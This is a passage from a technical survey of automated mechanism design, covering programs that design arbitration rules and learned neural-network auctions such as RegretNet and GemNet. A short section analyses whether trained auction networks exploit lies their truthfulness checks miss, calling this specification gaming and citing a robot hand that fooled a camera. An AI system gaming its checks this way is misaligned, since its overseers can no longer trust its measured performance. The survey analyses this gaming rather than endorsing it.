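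The result depends heavily on the prior. If the second person values the bridge at 11 and says so, they pay 6 when the first person reports a low value and 5.33 when the first reports a high one, for an average gain of 5.4. If they falsely report 2, they pay only 2 but sometimes get no bridge, and their average gain is again 5.4. Conitzer doesn't give this last figure, but it follows from his numbers. If the first person's chance of a high value were 0.7 instead of 0.6, lying would bring an average gain of 6.3 and honesty about 5.5. A program that maximises an objective often pushes a constraint to its limit like this, so a small error in the assumptions can break the constraint.

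Sandholm (2003), in *Automated Mechanism Design: A New Application Area for Search Algorithms?*, anticipated the objection that designers often don't know the prior. He answered that a large company buying from its usual suppliers knows a great deal about their costs, and that "it would be silly to ignore" this knowledge. This is a fair reason to use a prior, but a mechanism that works only if the prior is exactly right will still fail if the prior is slightly wrong.

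### The divorcing couple's painting

The first experiments, in *Applications of Automated Mechanism Design* (2003), included a divorce settlement that Conitzer works through in his thesis. A husband and wife jointly own a painting. An arbitrator can give it to either of them, keep it jointly owned and hang it in a museum, or burn it. Each spouse has low attachment to the painting with probability 0.8 and high attachment with probability 0.2, and only that spouse knows which.

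| Attachment | Gets the painting | Joint ownership | Other spouse gets it | Painting burned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2 | 1 | 0 | −10 |
| High | 100 | 50 | 0 | −10 |

The benevolent arbitrator wants to maximise the couple's total utility. The specification has no participation constraint and, at first, no payments. The program produced three designs, depending on how strictly the arbitrator required truthfulness and whether lotteries were allowed. The thesis doesn't give the averages in the last three rows of this table, but they can be calculated from its figures.

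| Reports | Strategyproof, no lotteries | Bayes-Nash, no lotteries | Bayes-Nash, with lotteries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both low | Husband | Joint ownership | Husband 57%, wife 43% |
| Only husband high | Husband | Husband | Husband |
| Only wife high | Husband | Wife | Wife |
| Both high | Husband | Burned | Husband 55%, burned 45% |
| Average total utility | 21.6 | 32.48 | About 35.1 |
| Average for a husband with low attachment | 2 | 0.8 | 0.91 |
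| Average for a wife with low attachment | 0 | 0.8 | 0.69 |

The first design has to ignore what the spouses report, because both types rank the four outcomes in the same order. If a report could change the outcome, one type would always want to make the other type's report, so the arbitrator can only pick one outcome in advance. Conitzer remarks that the program might equally have given the painting to the wife. It did not optimize for treating the spouses evenly, he explains, because "fairness is not part of the objective we specified".

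Leaving the painting in joint ownership also gives an average total of 21.6, so keeping the wife's half and taking it away scored the same under the objective. The program returned a design in which she loses her share whatever she says.

In the second design, the threat of burning the painting deters the spouses from lying. A spouse with low attachment who tells the truth gets 0.8 on average. If that spouse falsely reported high attachment, they would win the painting 80% of the time and see it burned 20% of the time, for an average of 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 10 = −0.4. If the arbitrator chose joint ownership instead of burning, the lie would yield an average of 1.8. The painting is burned only 4% of the time, and the threat allows the arbitrator to give it to a spouse who cares about it much more than the other does.

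The third design burns the painting less often but favours the husband, who expects 18.7 while the wife expects 16.4. This bias does not raise their total, which would still be 35.1 if the arbitrator tossed a coin to decide which spouse played the husband's part. Both spouses would then expect the same amount.

None of these designs accounts for the spouses already owning the painting. Suppose the arbitrator adds a participation constraint under which each spouse, whatever their attachment, must do at least as well on average as under joint ownership. If joint ownership counts as half a painting each, both types need at least half the painting on average, and more if it might burn. There is only one painting, so each type of each spouse must get exactly half on average, and it can never burn. The most the arbitrator can then achieve is 21.6, even if the spouses' attachments are public knowledge.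 All of the gain in the second and third designs came from making owners with low attachment worse off than under joint ownership.

Those owners lose little in the second design, getting 0.8 instead of 1, while owners with high attachment get 78 instead of 50. Spouses who didn't yet know how attached they would be to the painting would each expect 16.24 instead of 10.8, and might gladly agree to the change. But a spouse who already knows their attachment is low has reason to refuse, and under the specification they can't.

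The conflict here comes largely from the ban on payments. The thesis also considers an arbitrator who can charge the spouses but counts the money as lost to them. The best deterministic, strategyproof design gives the husband the painting unless the wife reports high attachment, in which case she gets it and pays 2. The total rises to 36.88, but a wife with low attachment still loses her half without compensation.

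If the spouses can pay each other, they can use a buyout rule. When only one reports high attachment, that spouse takes the painting and pays the other 10; otherwise they keep it jointly. This rule is strategyproof, never leaves either spouse worse off than under joint ownership, and brings the total to 37.28, the highest possible. Cramton and colleagues' work on dissolving partnerships would suggest that equal partners can often achieve this. The program didn't find the buyout because its specification evidently had no way for one spouse to pay the other.

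### An arbitrator who wants the money

In *Automated Mechanism Design for a Self-Interested Designer*, Conitzer and Sandholm also studied a designer who cares only about which outcome occurs and how much money comes in. The participation constraint is essential here because without it the designer could demand unlimited payments. Finding the most profitable deterministic mechanism is NP-complete even with one participant, but lotteries again make the problem tractable.

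They set every participant's fallback to zero and describe this as "without loss of generality". This is mathematically correct, because adding a constant to all of a type's utilities doesn't change what that type prefers, so a designer can always shift the scale until the true fallback is zero. For the jointly owned painting, that means subtracting 1 from each of the low type's utilities and 50 from each of the high type's. A designer who skips this step has in effect chosen whichever outcome has a utility of zero as the fallback.

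In the divorce example, that outcome is losing the painting to the other spouse. For an arbitrator who wants to maximise payments, the thesis keeps the original scale and requires only that neither spouse ends below zero. The program's best deterministic, strategyproof design sells the painting for 100 to a spouse who reports high attachment. If both report low attachment, the arbitrator burns it and pays each spouse 10. The threat of burning stops a highly attached spouse from reporting low attachment to get the painting cheaply.

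On these figures the arbitrator makes 23.2 on average, and both spouses always end with zero. A highly attached wife pays 100 for a painting she already half owned, and her husband gets nothing for his half. If the fallback had been joint ownership, the arbitrator could have made at most 15.68. When only one spouse reported high attachment, the arbitrator would sell that spouse the painting for 50 and give 1 of this to the other. So 15.68 of the 23.2 is value the arbitrator adds by moving the painting to someone who wants it more, and the other 7.52 comes out of what the couple already had.

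The fallback changed again in Conitzer's 2007 lecture slides, *Automated mechanism design*. He multiplied all the utilities by 100 and added 1,000, perhaps to avoid negative numbers, so zero now stood for a burned painting. The arbitrator's expected revenue became 4,320, or 43.2 on the original scale. The couple's preferences hadn't changed, but the fallback was now 10 worse for each spouse, so the arbitrator could take 20 more from them.

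### A truthful rating rule with other faults

Jameson, Hackl and Kleinbauer (2003), who were outside researchers, asked whether anyone would want to use such designs. In *Evaluation of Automatically Designed Mechanisms*, they applied the method to combining several people's ratings into one. Raters can manipulate an average. If two conference reviewers give a paper 4 out of 5 and a third thinks it deserves 3, the third can report 1 to bring the average down to 3.

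They had a program design a strategyproof rule for two raters and a five-point scale, on the assumption that a rater's dissatisfaction grows in proportion to the distance between the outcome and their own rating. The resulting rule was truthful and optimal for its objective, but they thought it unlikely that any conference chair would adopt it. They identified five properties it lacked:

- **Symmetry.** When the first rater said 4 and the second said 5, the outcome was 4. When they swapped ratings, it was 5.
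- **Determinism.** Some pairs of ratings led to odd-looking lotteries. Someone would have to hold a draw and then refuse all later changes, or raters could adjust their ratings slightly to get another draw.
- **Familiarity.** People can work out an average or a median in their heads, but they would have to look up the result of this rule.
- **Equity.** Ratings of 4 and 2 gave an outcome of 2. An outcome of 3 would have produced the same total satisfaction and divided it evenly.
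- **Robustness.** The rule was guaranteed to be truthful only if raters' dissatisfaction grew exactly as assumed.

Symmetry was the easiest to add because it requires only that certain probabilities be equal. These equalities also make the linear program smaller, and symmetry did not reduce total satisfaction in the two-rater tests. Restricting the probabilities to 0 and 1 makes the mechanism deterministic, but the computation is harder and the score may be worse.

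The objective could include equity as a penalty for the gap between the raters' satisfaction. This penalty cut the average gap from 1.49 to 0.88 on a seven-point scale, with no real loss in total satisfaction. Jameson and colleagues say that another kind of equity, where both raters have the same average satisfaction over all possible cases, can't be written into the objective. It could still be a constraint, since both averages are linear in the probabilities.

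They found no comparable way to add familiarity, which they call the most elusive of the five. Robustness was only partly achievable. Raters could report the shape of their preferences along with their rating, but each extra shape adds more types, and the computation grows quickly.

In one test, the program's rule contained probabilities such as 0.9594 and 0.2202, but performed no better than tossing a coin to choose between the two ratings. Jameson and colleagues compare this to overfitting: when many rules are equally good, the solver may return one with arbitrary features. The husband got the painting for much the same reason. With three raters, the program sometimes returned the median rule, which is familiar, deterministic and robust.

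With three raters and a five-point scale, ordinary averaging also did about as well as the program's designs, or slightly better, on satisfaction and equity combined, even when the last rater saw the other ratings and manipulated the result. A conference chair who insisted on a strictly truthful mechanism would have given up an easily understood rule for little benefit.

Sandholm argued that complexity and unfamiliarity were not fundamental objections, because participants don't need to understand the mechanism as long as they know that their best strategy is to take part and tell the truth. If the assumptions hold, this is a reasonable answer for someone deciding what to report, but it doesn't help the second rater who wants to know why the first rater's opinion counts for more.

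### Later work on adding constraints

Auction designers often have requirements that textbook auctions don't cover. When the American government sold radio spectrum, it wanted some licences to go to companies owned by women and members of minorities. *Constrained Automated Mechanism Design for Infinite Games of Incomplete Information* (Vorobeychik, Reeves and Wellman, 2012) describes a system that accepts arbitrary objectives and constraints and doesn't need a finite list of types. It proposes a rule, estimates how people would play under it, scores the result and tries again.

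Their participation constraint lets the designer set a different fallback for each type. They point out that a fallback of zero can be wrong even for a bidder who owns nothing, because staying out of an auction may give a competitor an advantage. They also add a minimum-revenue constraint to rule out mechanisms that no seller would run. Their example is a second-price auction that pays every bidder a billion dollars to attend, which still maximises welfare as they measure it.

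The system checks these constraints on a sample of types. A sample of 50 gives 95% confidence that at least 94% of types do no worse than their fallback, within a small tolerance. In most tests, the final design satisfied the constraint for every type, either as it stood or after adding a small payment to each bidder. But a rule that passed the check could still harm up to 6% of types, and these might be the owners with the most to lose.

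How a designer writes a requirement can also affect the search. In one set of auctions, where bidders disliked seeing their rivals gain, Vorobeychik and colleagues got better revenue and welfare when they included revenue in the objective instead of setting a fixed minimum for it.

Other researchers extended the approach to decisions made over time. *Automated Dynamic Mechanism Design* (2021) gives a linear program for designing mechanisms in which participants have no reason to misreport at any stage. *Efficient Algorithms for Planning with Participation Constraints* (2022) gives a fast, exact method for finding a plan that people without private information remain willing to follow. The problem becomes hard again if the designer must also give people a reason to report truthfully.

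Fairness can also be a constraint. In *Fair Allocation in Dynamic Mechanism Design* (2024), a seller must guarantee each group of buyers a minimum expected share of the goods. The most profitable mechanism departs from the efficient allocation only as far as the guarantee requires. A group that would otherwise fall short gets exactly the minimum, so the designer must choose the minimum carefully.

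## Auctions learned by neural networks, 2017 to 2026

Conitzer and Sandholm's linear programs filled in a table covering every combination of reports, and such tables soon become too large to compute. A neural network can replace the table. It is a formula with thousands of adjustable numbers, called weights, that takes any set of bids and returns what each bidder gets and pays. In *Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning*, Dütting, Feng and colleagues (2019) trained such networks to maximise revenue. They called the method RegretNet and released a first version in June 2017.

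"Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning" compared RegretNet with a linear program on an auction with two bidders and three items. Even with every value rounded to one of five levels, the linear program had about 100,000 variables and 4 million constraints, and it took 69 hours to solve. RegretNet took nine hours and needed no rounding. Because of the rounding, the linear program's auction sometimes charged bidders more than the items were worth to them when their values fell between the five levels.

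### Why two items are harder than one

Myerson's 1981 auction is the most profitable way to sell a single object to bidders whose values are independent. In the simplest case, his rule converts each bid *v* into a virtual value,

v − (1 − F(v))/f(v)

where *F*(*v*) is the probability that the bidder's value is below *v* and *f* is the corresponding density. The object goes to the bidder with the highest virtual value, or to nobody if every virtual value is negative. If values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the virtual value is 2v − 1, so the seller refuses any bid below 1/2.

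A seller with two items can earn more by offering them as a pair than by only selling them separately. Suppose one buyer's values for the items are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. Selling each item separately at 1/2 brings in 0.5 on average. Selling them only as a pair, at the best price of about 0.82, brings in 0.544, because the total value of a pair is easier to predict than the value of either item. The best possible scheme, which Alejandro Manelli and Daniel Vincent published in 2006, is a menu that offers either item for 2/3 or both for about 0.86. It brings in about 0.55 on average.

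The problem is harder with several bidders. A bidder can exaggerate the value of one item while playing down another, and theorists have no simple test for whether a rule rewards such lies. When Dütting and colleagues wrote, nobody had derived the best strategyproof auction for even two bidders and two items with uniformly distributed values. *Auction Learning as a Two-Player Game* (Rahme, Jelassi and Weinberg, 2020) cites proofs that the best multi-item auction can be intractable to compute and extremely long to write down, and that a seller can earn less from buyers who value everything more.

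### How RegretNet works

RegretNet consists of two networks that both take every bidder's bid for every item as input. For each item, the allocation network produces one score per bidder and one for leaving the item unsold. A function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1, so the auction cannot sell the same item twice.

The payment network outputs a fraction between 0 and 1 for each bidder, who pays that fraction of the reported value of their expected allocation. If Ada bids 0.8 for an item and has a 50% chance of getting it, her expected allocation is worth 0.4 at her bid, and with a fraction of 0.9 she pays 0.36. This architecture guarantees that, whatever weights training produces, an honest bidder never pays more than the expected value of their allocation. Bidding honestly is therefore at least as good as staying out, which is assumed to be worth zero.

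Truthfulness has no such guarantee. RegretNet measures it by regret, the most a bidder could gain by misreporting. In the notation of the earlier sections, with *b* standing for any possible report, it is

max over b of [v·a(b, w) − p(b, w)] − [v·a(v, w) − p(v, w)].

With several items, *v* and *a* are lists, and v·a is the sum of each item's value times its probability. Regret is never negative, because the honest report is one of the options. If average regret over all possible values is zero, the auction is strategyproof.

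The designer would like to maximise revenue while holding average regret at exactly zero. A method called the augmented Lagrangian turns this into a single quantity to minimise:

−(average revenue) + Σ λᵢRᵢ + (ρ/2)(Σ Rᵢ)²

Here *Rᵢ* is the average regret of bidder *i* over a sample of values, and *λᵢ* and *ρ* determine how heavily regret is penalized. If these weights were fixed, training would leave some regret wherever the extra revenue exceeded the penalty. The training program therefore raises each *λᵢ* at regular intervals by *ρ* times the remaining regret, and also raises *ρ* over time. Training mostly increases revenue at first and mostly removes regret later.

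The formula for regret contains a maximum over all possible lies, so the program uses gradient ascent to search for the most profitable one. For each bidder in each sampled auction, it starts from a false bid and takes 25 steps, each making the small change that most increases the bidder's gain. It then treats the final bid as the best lie and adjusts the network's weights to make that lie less profitable.

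### What the networks recovered and discovered

Dütting and colleagues trained RegretNet on 640,000 sampled sets of values and tested it on 10,000 new ones. In testing, they searched much more thoroughly for profitable misreports, taking 2,000 steps from each of 1,000 random starting points. In five cases with one bidder and two items, where theorists had already derived the best auction, RegretNet's revenue came within about 1% of the optimum, with measured regret below 0.001. When plotted, the learned allocation rules also nearly matched the theoretical ones.

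The method also produced auctions for cases that theory had not solved. For two bidders and two items, with values spread evenly between 0 and 1, RegretNet earned 0.878, compared with 0.833 from selling the items separately by Myerson's rule and 0.862 from the best auctions in the restricted families that earlier programs had searched. With five bidders and ten items, it earned more than selling the items separately or as a single bundle.

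But in the example with one buyer and two items, RegretNet earned 0.554, slightly more than the 0.550 that Dütting and colleagues give as the most any strategyproof auction can earn. They explain that this is possible because the regret is small but not zero. The revenue figure assumes that everyone bids honestly, although some bidders would do better by lying.

### The lies the search misses

RegretNet's truthfulness constraint can underestimate how much a bidder gains by lying, because training penalises only the lies that the search finds, and more profitable ones may exist. Suppose a bidder whose honest bid is 0.5 could gain 0.01 by bidding 0.45 and 0.05 by bidding 0.9, but would lose by bidding anything between 0.5 and 0.85. A search that starts near 0.5 and only moves to bids that increase the gain stops at 0.45 and gives an estimated regret of 0.01, although the bidder could gain 0.05.

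Dütting and colleagues prove that low regret on a large enough training sample implies low regret on new bidders. The theorem defines regret as a bidder's gain from the best possible lie, so it doesn't account for the error from a search that fails to find that lie.

Curry, Goldstein and colleagues measured the second error in *Certifying Strategyproof Auction Networks* (2020). They rebuilt RegretNet from piecewise-linear parts, in which each unit either outputs zero or passes its input through unchanged. A yes-or-no variable can describe each unit's state, so the whole network can be written as linear equations with some yes-or-no variables. An integer program, which is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers, can then search every possible bid and find the most profitable lie for a given set of true values. The result certifies that no other lie would gain the bidder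 more.

They trained three versions of the network on each of two auctions, both with two items, one with a single bidder and the other with two. Even with 1,000 steps, the ordinary search found between 53% and 84% of the certified average regret. For the first network, for example, the search found 0.014, while the certified figure was 0.019.

Curry and colleagues ran the ordinary search on 3,000 random sets of values and computed certificates for 1,000 different sets, so these percentages compare two averages. They do not show how much of the gain from the best lie the search found for each set. Chance differences between the samples cannot explain the gap, which in the first network is about nine times the sampling error implied by the published standard deviations.

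Average regret was usually below 1% of the most a bidder could gain, but at a few points it reached about 0.1, or 5%. The most profitable false bid was often far from the honest one, so a search that moves in small steps is likely to miss it.

Each certificate covers only one bidder and one exact set of true values, so a thousand of them show that average regret is low without proving that it is low everywhere. They are also slow to compute, averaging 161 seconds each with two bidders and three items.

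In one version, Curry and colleagues sped up the calculation of certificates by replacing the participation guarantee built into the architecture with a penalty in training. Certificates for the one-bidder auction then took 0.03 seconds instead of 7. But the participation constraint, which had held exactly, now held only approximately, and 5.5% of the sampled bidders paid more than their allocation was worth to them, by at most 0.005.

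### Gaming or approximation error

RegretNet's missing regret may be ordinary numerical error rather than gaming, because gradient ascent often stops short of the best answer. Curry and colleagues give this explanation and note that researchers who use similar searches to find inputs that fool image classifiers have the same trouble. Their experiments lack a comparison that would settle the matter, such as running the same search on networks that had never trained against it. If the search missed just as much regret on those networks, training would not be to blame.

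This error is arguably gaming because it runs in one direction and training selects for it. A search for profitable lies can underestimate regret but not overestimate it, whereas rounding errors go both ways equally often. If two networks have the same true regret, the one whose profitable lies are harder to find gets the better score. This resembles the robot hand that learned to hover in front of the camera.

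Most of the extra revenue probably came from regret that the trainers knew about and tolerated. Curry and colleagues' first network had revenue of 0.593, about 8% more than any strategyproof auction can earn. Its regret was 0.019, of which the search had already found 0.014. Accepting that 0.014 was a trade-off the designers could see, so specification gaming is a fair description only of the remaining 0.005, which was hidden from them.

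A small regret can still conceal a large overstatement of revenue. Rahme and colleagues use a formula, which they credit to the computer scientist Noam Nisan, for turning a slightly untruthful auction with one bidder into a truthful one. If the original has average revenue *P* and average regret *R*, the new auction earns at least

(√P − √R)².

The conversion offers the buyer every outcome of the original auction at a discount, a fraction *d* of its price, and lets the buyer choose. The discount is larger on expensive outcomes, which makes switching to a cheaper one less attractive. At the original prices, a buyer who switches from the honest outcome, at price *p*, to another, at price *q*, gains at most their regret *r*. The switch also changes their discount by d(q − p), and they make it only if their total gain is not negative, so q ≥ p − r/d. If *P* and *R* are the averages of *p* and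 *r*, average revenue is at least (1 − d)(P − R/d), and choosing d = √(R/P) gives the formula.

The network with revenue of 0.593 and certified regret of 0.019 appears to beat the best truthful auction by 8%, but its guaranteed revenue is only 0.40, less than the 0.5 earned by selling the two items separately at 1/2 each. The formula gives a minimum, and a cleverer repair might do much better.

Finding the most profitable false bid in an auction run by a neural network takes software and some skill, so the gains that regret measures would go to the most sophisticated bidders. Curry and colleagues compare this with school admissions in Boston, where some parents gained by misreporting their preferences while others didn't know to try. The city replaced the system with a strategyproof one on grounds of fairness.

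### Better searches and explicit budgets

Some researchers kept RegretNet's approach and improved the training. Rahme and colleagues found that training was very sensitive to the schedule for raising the penalty on regret. In an auction with five bidders and ten items, using the schedule meant for one bidder and two items gave about 30% less revenue than the right schedule. They replaced the changing penalties with a fixed objective based on the formula above. It is not known whether that formula holds for more than one bidder.

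"Auction Learning as a Two-Player Game" replaced RegretNet's step-by-step search for lies with a second neural network, the misreporter. The misreporter learns to predict the most profitable lie for any set of values, while the auctioneer network learns to earn revenue and leave the misreporter with little to gain. The resulting auctions earned about as much as RegretNet's with much less tuning. But the auctioneer still trains against an estimate of what bidders can gain by lying, so it can improve its score with auctions that reward kinds of lies the misreporter hasn't learned to find.

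*Optimal-er Auctions through Attention* (Ivanov, Safiulin and colleagues, 2022) introduced a new architecture, RegretFormer, whose attention layers weigh each bid against the other bids for the same item and the same bidder's other bids. The order in which bidders are listed doesn't affect the outcome unless the designer wants it to, a symmetry that Jameson and colleagues had found missing from their rating rule. The same network can also handle auctions of different sizes.

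RegretFormer's designers set in advance how much regret they will accept, as a percentage of revenue, and training adjusts the penalty until the network's regret reaches that budget. With the same budget, it earned more revenue than RegretNet. Ivanov and colleagues also tested lies found against one network on another, which can expose lies that a network's own search missed. An explicit budget lets designers choose the trade-off between revenue and truthfulness directly, whereas in RegretNet it depended on technical settings, but the regret is still only estimated.

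### Menus that a bidder's own report cannot change

A more thorough repair builds truthfulness into the auction's structure. Each bidder gets a menu of bundles and prices that depends only on the other bidders' reports. The bidder's own report only determines which option the auctioneer picks for them, so lying cannot get them a better one. In 1979, the economist Peter Hammond showed that every strategyproof mechanism works this way, even if its designer doesn't describe it as a menu. In a second-price auction, for example, each bidder can either buy the object at the highest rival bid or get nothing and pay nothing.

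When several bidders each choose from a menu, two might choose the same item. Dütting and colleagues had already built an exactly truthful network for a single bidder, where this can't happen. *GemNet* (Wang, Jiang and Parkes, 2024) extended the approach to several bidders. Its networks produce each bidder's menu from the other bidders' reports, and training maximises revenue with a penalty for menus that lead to conflicting choices.

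After training, a second stage removes the few conflicts that the penalty leaves. It goes through a grid of possible bids, and where two bidders would choose the same item, an integer program changes the prices as little as possible so that the auction can give every bidder their favourite option. This is always possible, because in the worst case the program can raise prices until a bidder prefers to buy nothing.

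To cover bids between the grid points, Wang and colleagues calculate a limit on how fast the networks' outputs can change as the bids change. From this they work out the most that any option's value to a bidder can rise or fall between a grid point and the edge of its cell. They then require the bidder's favourite option at each grid point to lead every alternative by at least twice that amount, so the bidder's choice stays the same throughout the cell even if the favourite loses as much as it can and an alternative gains as much as it can. A further margin ensures that small changes in the options themselves can't allocate more of an item than exists. The auction is therefore exactly strategyproof for all bids.

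GemNet's structure rules out profitable lies and its training discourages double sales, the reverse of RegretNet's arrangement. This helps because a double sale is much easier to detect. A program can find one by adding up the allocations for a given set of bids, but to find a profitable lie it has to search through all the bids someone might have made instead.

| Auction for two bidders and two items | Reported by | Revenue | Truthfulness |
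|---|---|---|---|
| Each item sold separately by Myerson's rule | Wang and colleagues | 0.833 | Exact |
| RegretNet | Dütting and colleagues | 0.878 | Estimated regret below 0.001 |
| Modified RegretNet, three versions | Curry and colleagues | 0.874 to 0.882 | Average certified regret of 0.011 to 0.017 |
| Auctioneer and misreporter | Rahme and colleagues | 0.879 | Estimated regret of 0.0006 |
| Better of RegretNet and RegretFormer | Wang and colleagues | 0.908 | Estimated regret of 0.0005 |
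| GemNet | Wang and colleagues | 0.878 | Exact |

GemNet's revenue equals the figure that Dütting and colleagues first published and is about 3% below the best result for a regret-based network. The optimal revenue is unknown, so nobody can tell whether GemNet failed to earn revenue it could have earned or the other network earned the extra through regret that the search missed. Wang and colleagues warn that the real regret may be higher than the estimate.

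Andrew Yao had derived the best auction for several bidders and two items when each value can take only two levels, so learned auctions could be checked against theory in these cases. In one of them, the optimal revenue is 12.740. GemNet earned exactly that, and a regret-based network earned 12.805, which is more than any truthful auction can earn.

The guarantee takes a lot of computation. For two bidders and two items, a grid of 100 by 100 points for each bidder led to 10,000 integer programs with an average of almost 550,000 yes-or-no variables each. Wang and colleagues cut this to about 3,500 programs with 28 such variables, mainly by not changing the parts of the menus that already worked. But the grid grows exponentially with the number of bidders and items, and their largest tests had either eight bidders or ten items.

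GemNet also guarantees participation by including in every menu the option of getting nothing and paying nothing, which the price adjustment never changes. A designer could give an owner the same kind of protection by adding an option to keep what they already have and pay nothing. Wang and colleagues didn't need this option because the seller owns everything at the start of their auctions.

### Checking and repairing a network for one item

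For a single item, truthfulness depends on the allocation rule being monotone, which is simple enough to verify. A rule is monotone if a winning bidder who raises their bid still wins when the other bids stay the same. Each bidder then faces a threshold that depends only on the rival bids, and wins by bidding above it. If winners pay that threshold, they can't influence the price, so bidding truthfully is safe, as in a second-price auction, where the threshold is the highest rival bid.

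If an allocation rule is not monotone, meaning that raising a bid can turn a win into a loss, no payment rule can ensure that bidders never gain by misreporting their values. For example, a bidder might win with a bid of 0.5 but lose with a bid of 0.7. If winners pay no more than their bids and losers pay nothing, a bidder who values the object at 0.7 gains at least 0.2 by bidding 0.5 instead.

Myerson's rule is monotone when bidders' values are independent, because raising a bid then affects only the bidder's own virtual value. When values are correlated, a higher bid also changes what the seller infers about the rivals, and it can raise a rival's virtual value by more than the bidder's own. The natural extension of Myerson's rule is then often not monotone. With three or more bidders, it is NP-hard even to approximate the best deterministic auction that never leaves an honest bidder with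 a loss. (That condition rules out Crémer and McLean's side bets.)

In *Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation*, Guo, Liu and Conitzer (2026) train a very small network, with two layers of 20 units, to imitate this flawed extension. The flaws are mostly small patches in which the wrong bidder wins, and a small network tends to smooth them over because it can't reproduce fine detail.

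They then check the result with integer programs like those Curry and colleagues used. For each possible winner and alternative outcome, a program looks for the largest increase in the winner's bid that would produce the alternative. If no such increase exists in any case, the network is monotone for every possible set of bids. The allocation determines the prices, so the method doesn't need a second network to set them.

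When a network fails the check, Guo and colleagues can train a new one from another random start, or continue training the same one with a penalty on the violations the check found. If neither works, they repair the auction as it runs. Suppose that, for some set of rival bids, the network would give Ada the object if she bid between 0.4 and 0.5 or above 0.6, but not if she bid between 0.5 and 0.6. The repair sets her price at 0.6, so she no longer wins in the lower range. This always restores truthfulness, but it leaves the object unsold if she bids 0.45.

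They tested the method on 65 distributions of correlated values. The true optimum is unknown, so they compared revenue with the flawed extension's theoretical revenue, which is an upper bound on what any auction of this kind can earn. For 17 distributions with two bidders, the method fell short of this bound by an average of 0.26%. The best alternative, a version of RegretNet they modified so that it also passed the check, fell short by 2.7%.

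| Number of bidders | New method | Verified RegretNet | Second-price auction with the best reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two (17 distributions) | 0.26% | 2.7% | 4.2% |
| Three (10 distributions) | 0.36% | 3.6% | 3.9% |
| Five (10 distributions) | 0.87% | 2.8% | 2.4% |

With five bidders, RegretNet raised less revenue than an ordinary second-price auction once it had to be truly strategyproof. Guo and colleagues conclude that violations of truthfulness had inflated its published revenue. Their comparison is a little harsh on RegretNet, since they gave it the same number of training steps as their own method and did not tune it much. It also trained only on sampled values, while their method used the exact distribution.

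The researchers tried to break their own method by having a program construct two distributions that would make the flawed extension as misleading as possible. Retraining alone was not enough on these distributions. After 100 attempts on the harder one, the best network that was monotone without penalties or repairs earned 0.452, compared with 0.463 when they were used.

Results on three sets of real bids are encouraging but less reliable. The average shortfall was 2.0%, compared with 22% for the second-price auction with a reserve. One dataset consisted of 13 eBay auctions of second-hand handheld computers in which the same two people had bid. The study also treats past bids as bidders' true values, even though people made them under different rules and may have bid strategically. If the assumed distribution is wrong, revenue will fall, but the auction will remain strategyproof. This protection,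 which the bridge mechanism in Conitzer's thesis lacked, comes from checking every possible bid, regardless of how likely it is.

### Fairness and advertising markets

An exactly truthful auction can still produce outcomes its participants would object to. With one buyer and two items, the menu that maximises revenue leaves the buyer with neither item a third of the time, even though the seller has no use for them. A designer who has other aims has to include them in the specification.

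ProportionNet, which Kevin Kuo and colleagues built in 2020, was an early attempt to make learned auctions for online advertising fairer. In these auctions, advertisers bid for opportunities to show ads to particular users. If other advertisers bid heavily for women's attention, a job ad may be shown mostly to men, even though the employer bid the same for everyone. ProportionNet adds a penalty to RegretNet's training objective when the allocations for two similar users differ by more than a set amount.

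This constraint protects people who don't bid, whose interests a participation constraint wouldn't cover. Violations are also easier to measure than regret, because a program can compare two allocations without searching for profitable false bids. Deciding which users count as similar is harder, and the designer has to do it before training. Later researchers tried to learn such norms from people's judgements of example outcomes.

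Curry and colleagues wrote in 2020 that they knew of no learned auction in use. Within a year, researchers from Alibaba and Shanghai Jiao Tong University reported deploying one, called Deep GSP, on a large e-commerce advertising platform. In the usual format, the platform ranks advertisements by a score and charges advertisers according to the competition below them. Deep GSP keeps this format but uses a neural network to learn the score. A second system, Deep Neural Auction, followed on Alibaba's shopping site Taobao in 2021.

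These systems maximise a weighted mix of measures that the platform chooses, such as revenue, clicks, purchases and the value of goods sold. Clicks and purchases stand in for whether users find the advertisements useful, which is harder to observe. An auction could therefore score well by showing people things they click on and later regret.

Deep GSP requires the allocation to be monotone, for the same reason as in Guo and colleagues' work. It also adds a constraint that standard auction theory doesn't include. When the platform changes its mix of objectives, the new auction must not change advertisers' payoffs too abruptly. Advertisers have no legal claim to last month's results, but they have built budgets and businesses around them. The constraint gives some weight to that existing position, which a fallback of zero would leave out.

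## Tax schedules learned in simulation, 2020 to 2022

Advertisers who dislike a platform's auction can spend their money elsewhere, but few people can opt out of income tax, so tax theory usually has no participation constraint. It treats a person's earnings mainly as something the government can observe. In 2020, researchers at the software company Salesforce and at Harvard University built the AI Economist, a program that used reinforcement learning to set tax rates for small simulated economies in which the workers were also learning.

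### How economists choose a marginal rate

A utilitarian government aims to maximize total wellbeing. It has a reason to redistribute income because an extra dollar usually matters more to a poor person than to a rich one. F. Y. Edgeworth pointed out in 1897 that such a government would leave all its citizens with the same income after tax if it knew everything about them.

William Vickrey and James Mirrlees pointed out that the government sees what people earn, but not how productive they are or how hard they work. If it taxes high earners too heavily, a productive person can work less and pass for an unproductive one, much as a bidder in an auction can hide what an item is worth to them with a false bid.

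In *Using Elasticities to Derive Optimal Income Tax Rates*, Saez (2001) expressed the best tax schedule through quantities that economists can try to measure. The marginal rate τ(z) is the share of the next dollar that the government takes from someone earning *z*:

τ(z) = (1 − G(z)) / (1 − G(z) + α(z)e(z))

The elasticity *e* measures how strongly people respond to tax. It is the percentage by which income rises when the share of each extra dollar that people keep rises by 1%. If *e* is 0.25, raising the tax rate from 50% to 55% cuts the share people keep by 10% and their income by about 2.5%.

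The shape of the income distribution enters through α(z) = z·f(z)/(1 − F(z)), where *f* is the density of incomes at *z* and 1 − *F* is the fraction of people who earn more. When α is high, a higher rate at *z* would discourage the many people who earn about that much, while few people earn more and would simply pay the extra tax.

*G* depends on welfare weights. A person's weight is how much the objective improves when that person gets another dollar. *G*(*z*) is the average weight of everyone earning more than *z*, scaled so that the population average is 1. The weights are a moral choice, and economists can also use the formula in reverse to infer which weights would justify an existing tax schedule.

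To see where the formula comes from, suppose the government slightly raises the rate on a narrow band of income around *z*. Everyone above the band pays a little more. Each dollar is worth *G* to those who pay it and 1 when the government shares it among everybody, so the gain is (1 − F)(1 − G). People inside the band now earn less, so the government loses τ/(1 − τ) × e·z·f in tax. At the best rate the gain equals the loss, and rearranging gives the formula.

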